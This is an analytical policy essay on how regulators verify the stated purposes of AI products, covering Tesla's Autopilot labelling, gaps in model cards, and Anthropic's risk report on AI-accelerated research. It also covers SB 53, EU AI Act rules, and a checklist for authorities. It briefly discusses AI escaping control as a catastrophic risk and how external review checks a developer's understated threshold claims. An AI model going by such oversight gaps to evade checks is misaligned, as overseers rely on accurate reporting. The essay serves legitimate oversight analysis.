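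In late 2020, Tesla's lawyers told the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the company's feature for steering on city streets was Level 2 and that they expected the final release to stay at that level. On a call in March 2021, Tesla's director of Autopilot software conceded that Elon Musk's predictions of full autonomy that year did not match engineering reality, according to the DMV's notes. Tesla therefore did not have to treat its customers' use of the feature as autonomous vehicle testing.

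Tesla's advertising to buyers, by contrast, used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described trips that needed no action from the person in the driver's seat. The California DMV challenged this advertising and filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023. It said the cars could not drive themselves when the advertisements appeared and still could not, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*.

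In 2025, an administrative law judge found that Tesla's use of the term "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law, and proposed suspending its manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalties, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*. It permanently stayed the manufacturing licence suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the term before the dealer licence was at risk. Tesla had already dropped "Full Self-Driving Capability", and in February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had taken corrective action and avoided suspension (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*).

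Tesla described its cars modestly to the regulator that could impose testing duties and ambitiously to the people who bought them, as the incentives would predict. But the DMV found that the cars could not drive themselves, which supports the Level 2 label as a description of what they could do. The exaggeration was in the advertising, and the label's accuracy is enough to explain why Tesla used it, without assuming a hidden motive.

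Tesla's label is easier to challenge as a statement of purpose. William Widen and Philip Koopman argued in a 2022 law review article that Tesla's road tests were tests of a Level 4 system, because the company's stated goal was a car that would drive itself. In their view, having a driver supervise an unfinished product does not change what its maker is designing. The advertising case did not settle this argument. The record shows a clear gap between Tesla's label and its public goal, and a legal benefit from the label, but it does not show that Tesla chose the label for that benefit.

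The case also suggests what F can amount to in practice. Tesla profited from the old names for years, then changed its wording and kept its licences. A regulator can also weaken its own case by tolerating a contradiction for a long time. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) notes that Tesla argued in its defence that the DMV had known about the branding for years.

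### What model documentation leaves out

Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most often. They completed the sections on limitations and evaluation in about one card in six, and the section on environmental impact in about one in fifty.

Developers wrote most readily about the work they had just done and skipped the parts that required extra tests. This explanation fits the pattern and is simpler than fear of liability, though that fear might well lead a developer to leave out limitations. Developers omitted the section on energy use most often, although disclosing it creates hardly any legal risk. The researchers also collected the cards before the AI Act came into force, so avoiding its duties cannot have been a common motive. The study is a useful historical baseline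 and shows a gap in documentation without a legal reason for it.

Liang's team also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found that weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards. This suggests users reward fuller documentation, although the association was only moderate.

Large companies are not consistently better at disclosure. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores major developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. In the December 2025 edition, Alexander Wan and colleagues reported that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had added companies and made the test harder with new indicators, which explains part of the fall.

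Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. Information about use and impact matters most here, because an official who suspects that a developer has excluded a use only on paper needs to know what customers do with the product. Withholding this information helps a company that wants to deny knowledge of risky uses, but it also protects business secrets and customers' privacy. Copyright claims give companies a plausible legal reason, unrelated to intended purpose, to stay silent about training data. The researchers suggest that companies in the middle of the ranking have a commercial reason to stay there, since they avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little by aiming for a high one.

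### Anthropic's August risk report

In 2026 an outside evaluator could, unusually, compare a developer's public account with a private one. Anthropic's August risk report covered whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's research, the threshold in its safety policy. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

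METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing the speed-up as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two. METR's criticism is therefore that the public wording understated how close the company was to the threshold, though the underlying numbers differed little.

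The wording mattered because the estimate was so uncertain. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Because this range spanned the threshold, "not yet", "about" and "plausibly above" were all defensible descriptions of the same evidence, but only "not yet" meant that the threshold had not been crossed. In November, Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed it.

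A company that publicly commits to safety measures at a threshold may have a legal motive to avoid announcing that it has reached that threshold, but several facts count against this explanation. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in the same report that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a more powerful model that it did not plan to release. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had no obligation to publish some of the alarming information.

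Anthropic also gave METR the private version, knowing that METR would publish its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that in September the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in a system card. In early November, according to Cotra, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company determined to conceal the acceleration would be unlikely to have taken these steps. The evidence shows a gap between what Anthropic wrote privately and what it wrote publicly, but a legal motive for that gap is only a possibility.

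Outsiders still cannot judge the gap fully. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers, which is the kind of disclosure cost Verrecchia described. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Even if a company's commercial reason for secrecy is sincere, the secrecy can leave readers with the less alarming version.

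Outside review seems to have some effect on the wording. METR concluded that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its argument that the risk was low. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it expected the company to revise the public text in line with an updated review.

### Pressures in the other direction

Advertising is the strongest everyday pressure against understatement. A recruiter will not buy a ranking tool that its maker describes only as a drafting aid, so a company that understates its product on every channel also loses sales. Regulators' overclaiming cases show that many companies will risk a penalty to exaggerate. But advertising encourages broad claims about what a product can do, and a company can make those while keeping its list of permitted uses short. Tesla did much the same when it advertised autonomy while telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

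Investors want more specific information, and securities law makes it risky for a company to hide where its revenue comes from. These pressures are strongest on companies that are listed or about to be. A small private firm with a few shareholders, which by this calculation is the most tempted to understate, may never publish a prospectus.

Duties to warn also discourage silence. If a provider knows that its model compares people unreliably and doesn't tell anyone, an injured user has a stronger claim. The provider can meet the duty by naming the use and warning against it, but that warning also helps it argue that the system's intended purpose is narrow. Liability law therefore discourages vague descriptions more than narrow ones. It seriously hinders an exclusion in name alone only when a court asks why the software performed a task that the provider had warned against.

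California has gone further and banned some misleading statements. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead the public about whether they follow it.

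SB 53 is one of the few laws that penalize a developer for making its model sound safer than it is, even if nobody buys anything because of the statement. But it is limited to catastrophic risk, which means, roughly, the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, cyberattacks or an AI system that escapes control. Concealing a product's role in hiring falls far outside this definition.

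The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic could probably have relied on this exemption in August if anyone had challenged the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate was below two, and METR's reviewers mostly leaned the same way about July. A challenger would first have to show that the threshold was part of the framework the company had published under the Act, or that the phrase misdescribed a catastrophic risk. The private sentence about plausibly exceeding the factor would be the best evidence against the company.

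The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, well below the AI Act's 3 percent, so the fine alone would not change the result of a large developer's cost-benefit calculation.

Other parts of SB 53 may deter understatement more, because they create records. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model that lists its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, whereas no article of the AI Act requires a public model card. Developers may redact trade secrets from published documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator who suspects that a developer understated a risk can look for the original and compare the two texts, as METR did with Anthropic's.

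## Checking the stated purpose against capability and actual use

To judge whether a company means its exclusion clause, an authority can look at what customers do with the product, what the software can do, and what the company has done to prevent the excluded use. The wording alone is not enough, because another company could publish the same clause without meaning it.

| Evidence | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
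|---|---|---|---|
| Observed use | A drafting aid that many customers use to rank applicants | Anything before launch, and work customers do in their own systems | Access to records, and customers' privacy |
| Capability | A function the provider denies, or a model that is dangerous whatever its label | Whether anybody uses the function, or the provider wants them to | Skilled testers, who must repeat the work for each version |
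| Safeguards | A seller that forbids a use but lets the software do it | Harmful uses that look just like lawful ones | Deciding what is adequate, then testing it |

### What developers know about use

The largest chatbot companies publish studies of their own users. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues used language models to label messages from about 1.1 million conversations, so no researcher had to read them. The sample covered adults on consumer plans from May 2024 to June 2025. By the end of that period, 73 percent of messages were unrelated to work.

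Anthropic uses a similar method for Claude. Its Economic Index matches conversations to a US government list of occupational tasks, and later editions also separate work, coursework and personal use.

| Kind of use | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 5.7% of messages, including fitness, beauty and self-care | About 1.6% of conversations ask for personal guidance on health or wellness (2026) |
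| Education | About 10% of messages are tutoring or teaching | 12% of conversations are coursework (February 2026) |
| Law | No separate category | About 1% of conversations match legal tasks (early 2025) |
| Jobs | No category for recruitment | About 1.6% of conversations ask for career guidance (2026) |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the studies count different things. The shares also change quickly. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of Claude conversations between November 2025 and February 2026. A small share can still be a large number of messages. ChatGPT handled about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so 5.7 percent is roughly a billion a week.

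These figures have a more basic weakness for classification because they describe topics rather than legal purposes. Career guidance is mostly help for job seekers, which the Commission's draft guidelines leave outside Annex III. An employer who pastes in forty CVs might be counted under writing or information-seeking in the ChatGPT study. The study's sample also leaves out business accounts, which most recruiters would use.

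In a 2025 study, Anthropic analyzed about 74,000 conversations by people with university email addresses. About 7 percent were about assessing students' work, and in nearly half of those the educator handed most of the task to Claude. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists evaluating learning outcomes as a high-risk use. The study shows that a developer can find such a use by examining its records, and that Anthropic knew about this one more than two years before the high-risk duties begin.

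An authority should ask for a figure that fits the legal question, such as the share of business accounts that uploaded ten or more CVs in one session during the last three months. A developer with tools for measuring usage can answer with little effort and without disclosing anyone's messages. A small provider may not keep such records, and some business contracts bar the provider from looking at customers' data.

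### When knowledge of a use becomes intent

Article 3(12) of the AI Act does not mention what a provider knows, so ranking applicants does not become a system's intended purpose just because the provider has a private spreadsheet showing that a third of uploads are CVs.

American copyright law has dealt with the same problem since *Sony v. Universal* (1984). The Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a video recorder liable merely for knowing that some buyers would copy films illegally, because the machine had substantial lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), it held that a file-sharing company could be liable because the company had taken active steps to encourage copying. The company had courted users of an earlier illegal service, and its advertising revenue rose as people copied more. It had also built no filter, though the Court said this alone would not have been enough. In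 *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the Court held that an internet provider is not liable just because it keeps serving customers it knows are infringing copyright. Similarly, under the FDA's rule on doctors' unapproved uses of devices, a manufacturer's knowledge of those uses can support a finding of intent but cannot be its only basis.

These cases don't bind European officials, but they suggest looking at what the company did after it learned of the use. Suppose Tessel discovers that a third of the uploads to its drafting aid are CVs. If it then adds a button labelled "sort by fit", the button and its help page are evidence of intended purpose under Article 3(12). If it warns the customers uploading CVs and limits batch uploads, its exclusion clause looks sincere. If it does nothing, its stated purpose probably stands, but Tessel will find it hard to argue in a liability case that the use was unforeseeable.

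Companies can also use usage figures to promote a product. When OpenAI introduced a health section in ChatGPT in January 2026, it announced that more than 230 million people a week were already asking health and wellness questions. It also said that the feature was not for diagnosis or treatment. The figure alone proved only that OpenAI knew people were using ChatGPT this way. When a company cites such a figure as the reason for a product, that is reasonable evidence that it wants the use, but not that it wants the part that amounts to diagnosis.

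Article 72 of the Act requires providers to collect evidence of how their products perform after sale, but only if they have admitted a high-risk purpose. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template. A provider that excludes high-risk uses only on paper has no such duty, so fewer records exist for checking the least reliable descriptions.

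### Duties that depend on capability

Under the AI Act, a developer's intentions matter little for general-purpose models. Article 3(63) covers a model capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however the developer sells it. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission proposed a rule of thumb that a model that generates text, speech, images or video probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations.

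Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Its provider takes on heavier duties and must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of business users. A statement that the model is "for creative writing" does not affect the presumption, the duties or the Commission's power to designate.

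Training compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is crude because better methods let a smaller model match an older, larger one. Since the developer still supplies the figure, the rule replaces an incentive to describe a purpose narrowly with one to undercount operations.

Capability would be a poor test for Annex III. Almost any current chat assistant can rank a pile of CVs, so the test would put almost every assistant in the high-risk class and erase the distinction that legislators drew. Testing capability is more useful for checking particular statements. If Tessel tells an authority that its software cannot score applicants, an official can upload thirty invented CVs and ask for the best five. A successful ranking would quickly disprove the statement, but a failed attempt would be weaker evidence because a different request might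 have worked.

### The ban on intimate-image generators

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned some systems on grounds that combine purpose, capability and safeguards. Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material.

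Under Article 5(1a), a provider breaks the ban by selling such a system in either of two situations. One is that generating the material is the system's intended purpose. The other has several conditions, all of which must hold:

- the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome";
- a user can get that output without significant technical modification;
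- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

For an ordinary image generator, then, safeguards decide the case. A stated purpose can convict a provider but cannot acquit one. Capability alone is not enough either, because recital 12 leaves providers free to develop the technical ability to generate images. The likely results in four cases are:

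| System | Is the provider in breach? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| App advertised as able to undress anyone in a photograph | Yes | That is its intended purpose, and it does not collect consent |
| Fashion image generator whose terms forbid nudity, but which produces it on simple request | Yes | The output is foreseeable and repeatable, and a clause does not stop it |
| The same generator with working filters, which a user defeats with a new trick and the provider then repairs | Probably not | The safeguards are adequate and the provider corrects misuse |
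| Openly published model that a stranger retrains at length on explicit images | Probably not | The output needed significant technical modification |

The stated purpose still has some role. Recital 12 lists usage restrictions as a possible safeguard, alongside filters, refusal training and abuse detection, so a clause restricting use can be part of an adequate set of safeguards. Purpose also matters for deployers, who break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material. Someone who uses a poorly protected generator for lawful pictures, or who produces a prohibited image by accident, does not break it.

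The hardest word to apply will be "adequate". The article requires safeguards that reliably prevent the output, while the recital accepts state-of-the-art measures that "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Providers will quote the recital. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret articles, and no filter stops everything. As with Pieces Technologies' error rate, if testers make 300 varied attempts to produce the prohibited output and all fail, they can be about 95 percent confident only that fewer than one such attempt in a hundred would succeed. On a service that receives a million attempts a month, that could still mean nearly 10,000 images, so authorities have to consider the number of users as well as the failure rate. For child sexual abuse material, officials must first check that national law lets them test. Recital 13 mentions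 legitimate testing as an example of activity that the ban should not prevent.

Legislators drafted the ban quickly. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council and Parliament added it during 2026, and the final text is more detailed than either institution's version. The digital-rights network EDRi accepts that the harm is real but objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban and bypassed the review procedure in Article 112, which exists for such changes. It is too early to say whether the haste did any damage, since authorities have had the power for only a few days. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

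Penalties for breaching the ban on AI "nudification" apps are much higher than for high-risk breaches. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* gives a maximum of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that small and medium-sized companies also have a lower cap under the ban, but small mid-caps do not. A small mid-cap with €140 million in turnover could be fined up to €35 million under the ban, compared with €4.2 million for an undeclared recruitment tool.

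The European Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on the first day how they keep such apps off their services. This is an easy way to find sellers, because they have to describe their apps to attract users, whatever they put in the terms of use.

A duty to prevent suits this harm because the law forbids the output itself. A filter can often recognise a naked body, and a provider can ask for proof of consent. But a ranked list of people looks the same whether it comes from an employer, a student practising with invented CVs or a football coach. To prevent every forbidden ranking, a provider would have to block much lawful work or find out who each customer is. Extending the rule to all of Annex III would therefore be far more burdensome than applying it to images, and would probably work less well.

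### What an intent requirement lets through: elections

Annex III includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, but leaves out systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy, which had criticised the requirement of intent, looks at how the Commission would apply it.

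Under the draft guidelines, a system must be directed towards electoral influence and not "merely be incidentally capable of it". The main exclusion is the general recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see on a social network. The Commission concedes that such systems can influence political opinions in practice, but it leaves them out, even if they reach millions of people, because political content is only part of what they recommend. A chatbot built to win votes for one candidate is high-risk even if it has only twenty users and persuades none of them, since the Commission does not require proof of an effect.

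Some gaps have causes other than the intent requirement. Software that analyses donors or writes campaign material is outside the class because voters are not directly exposed to its output. EPD proposes including voter analysis systems of the kind associated with Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data to profile voters, when their results feed directly into messages to voters. That is a better criterion than the analytical technique, although an official would need the campaign's records to apply it.

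EPD considers the draft a step forward overall, partly because it covers AI used to target political advertisements, which EPD had feared would be left out. EPD also notes that the Commission would exclude general chatbots with sufficient safeguards, such as those that clearly decline to give voting advice or offer only neutral facts about candidates and procedures. This implies that a chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voter advice tool.

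This approach adds a safeguards test to a rule whose wording depends on intention. The test is practical because an official can apply it by asking the chatbot a dozen questions. Its legal basis is weaker than the image ban's, because Parliament and the Council wrote safeguards into Article 5 but not into the entry on elections. A missing safeguard is at best indirect evidence of what the provider intends. EPD asks the Commission to state the rule openly and specify which safeguards are enough.

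The Digital Services Act covers part of what the intent test leaves out. It requires the largest platforms, but not smaller services, to assess and reduce risks to elections, whatever the purpose of their recommender systems. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* concerns measures that the largest platforms should take against manipulation and risks from generative AI.

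### The case for keeping a test based on statements

The high-risk duties begin before sale, so a test based on actual use would come too late. Tessel might learn that its drafting aid was high-risk only after enough customers had misused it. By then it would already be in breach, and it would be fined for failing to predict their behaviour.

Written statements, such as a brochure, also let a buyer, an insurer and authorities in two countries all check the same description of a product's purpose. Usage has no natural cut-off for deciding what a product is for. If 5 percent of uploads are CVs, it is hard to say why that should make a product a recruitment tool when 4 percent does not, and the figure could change every month.

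Another argument is that the employer should be responsible if it ranks applicants in breach of clear terms of use, because it chose to do so and knows the vacancy, the applicants and the consequences. The Act already lets responsibility pass to a customer that changes a system's purpose. Holding the provider responsible for its customers' misuse would also push it to read their documents, which few customers would want.

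These arguments are strong for a company that has no further involvement with its software after selling it. They are weaker for one that runs the service itself, receives complaints and can quickly change the product for every user. Once such a company has received repeated reports of the same misuse, it can foresee more of it. The image ban reflects this difference, since recital 12 suggests that providers who keep control of a system, for instance through a web interface, could follow up reports of misuse. Legislators can also give notice without relying on the seller's description, as the ban shows, although "state of the art" is a less certain standard than a list of uses.

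None of the arguments justifies accepting a false statement. Notice and predictability are reasons to let a provider define its product in advance and then hold the provider to that definition, which requires someone to check the definition against the product's capabilities and actual use.

### Capacity to verify

In November 2026, the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of government, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests for information with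 evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

The letter is about the most advanced models and does not discuss Annex III, but its point about self-declaration applies there too. Some checks need little more than arithmetic. If a developer used 10,000 chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second, it would reach the 10^25 threshold in a million seconds, or about twelve days. An inspector with the chip count, the dates and the cloud invoices could tell whether a declared figure is plausible. Checking test results takes more work, because the inspector has to rerun a sample of the tests on the same version.

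Supervision still consists largely of asking developers questions. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where the EU was affected and what they changed afterwards. Recital 29 of the amendment by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise at the AI Office, but it sets no number and does not bind the budget.

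### An order of checks for a small authority

An authority with few staff should choose which products to check by the harm they could do, the number of people affected and the complaints received. For each product, it can start with the checks that take the least work and stop when it has enough evidence to act.

1. **Read the dated statements.** If a video or customer story promotes a listed use, the file may already settle the class.
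2. **Buy the product and try the excluded task.** EU market surveillance law lets authorities obtain samples under a cover identity. A day is usually enough to find out whether the software refuses, warns or complies.
3. **Ask the provider narrow questions.** How many accounts show signs of the excluded use, when did the company find out, and what did it change? Misleading answers carry their own fine.
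4. **Ask a few customers.** Their training material and saved instructions show what the sales staff taught them, and whether a customer has taken on the provider's duties.
5. **Request internal documents.** Release notes, test reports and sales correspondence are most useful once the earlier answers show which ones to ask for.
6. **Commission technical tests.** Outside experts are worth paying for when the evidence conflicts and the possible harm is serious, or when the class depends on what would happen if a safety-related component failed.

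When an authority suspects that a product generates intimate images, it should confirm that the test is lawful and then start with the second check, because the provider's terms cannot show that the product is compliant.
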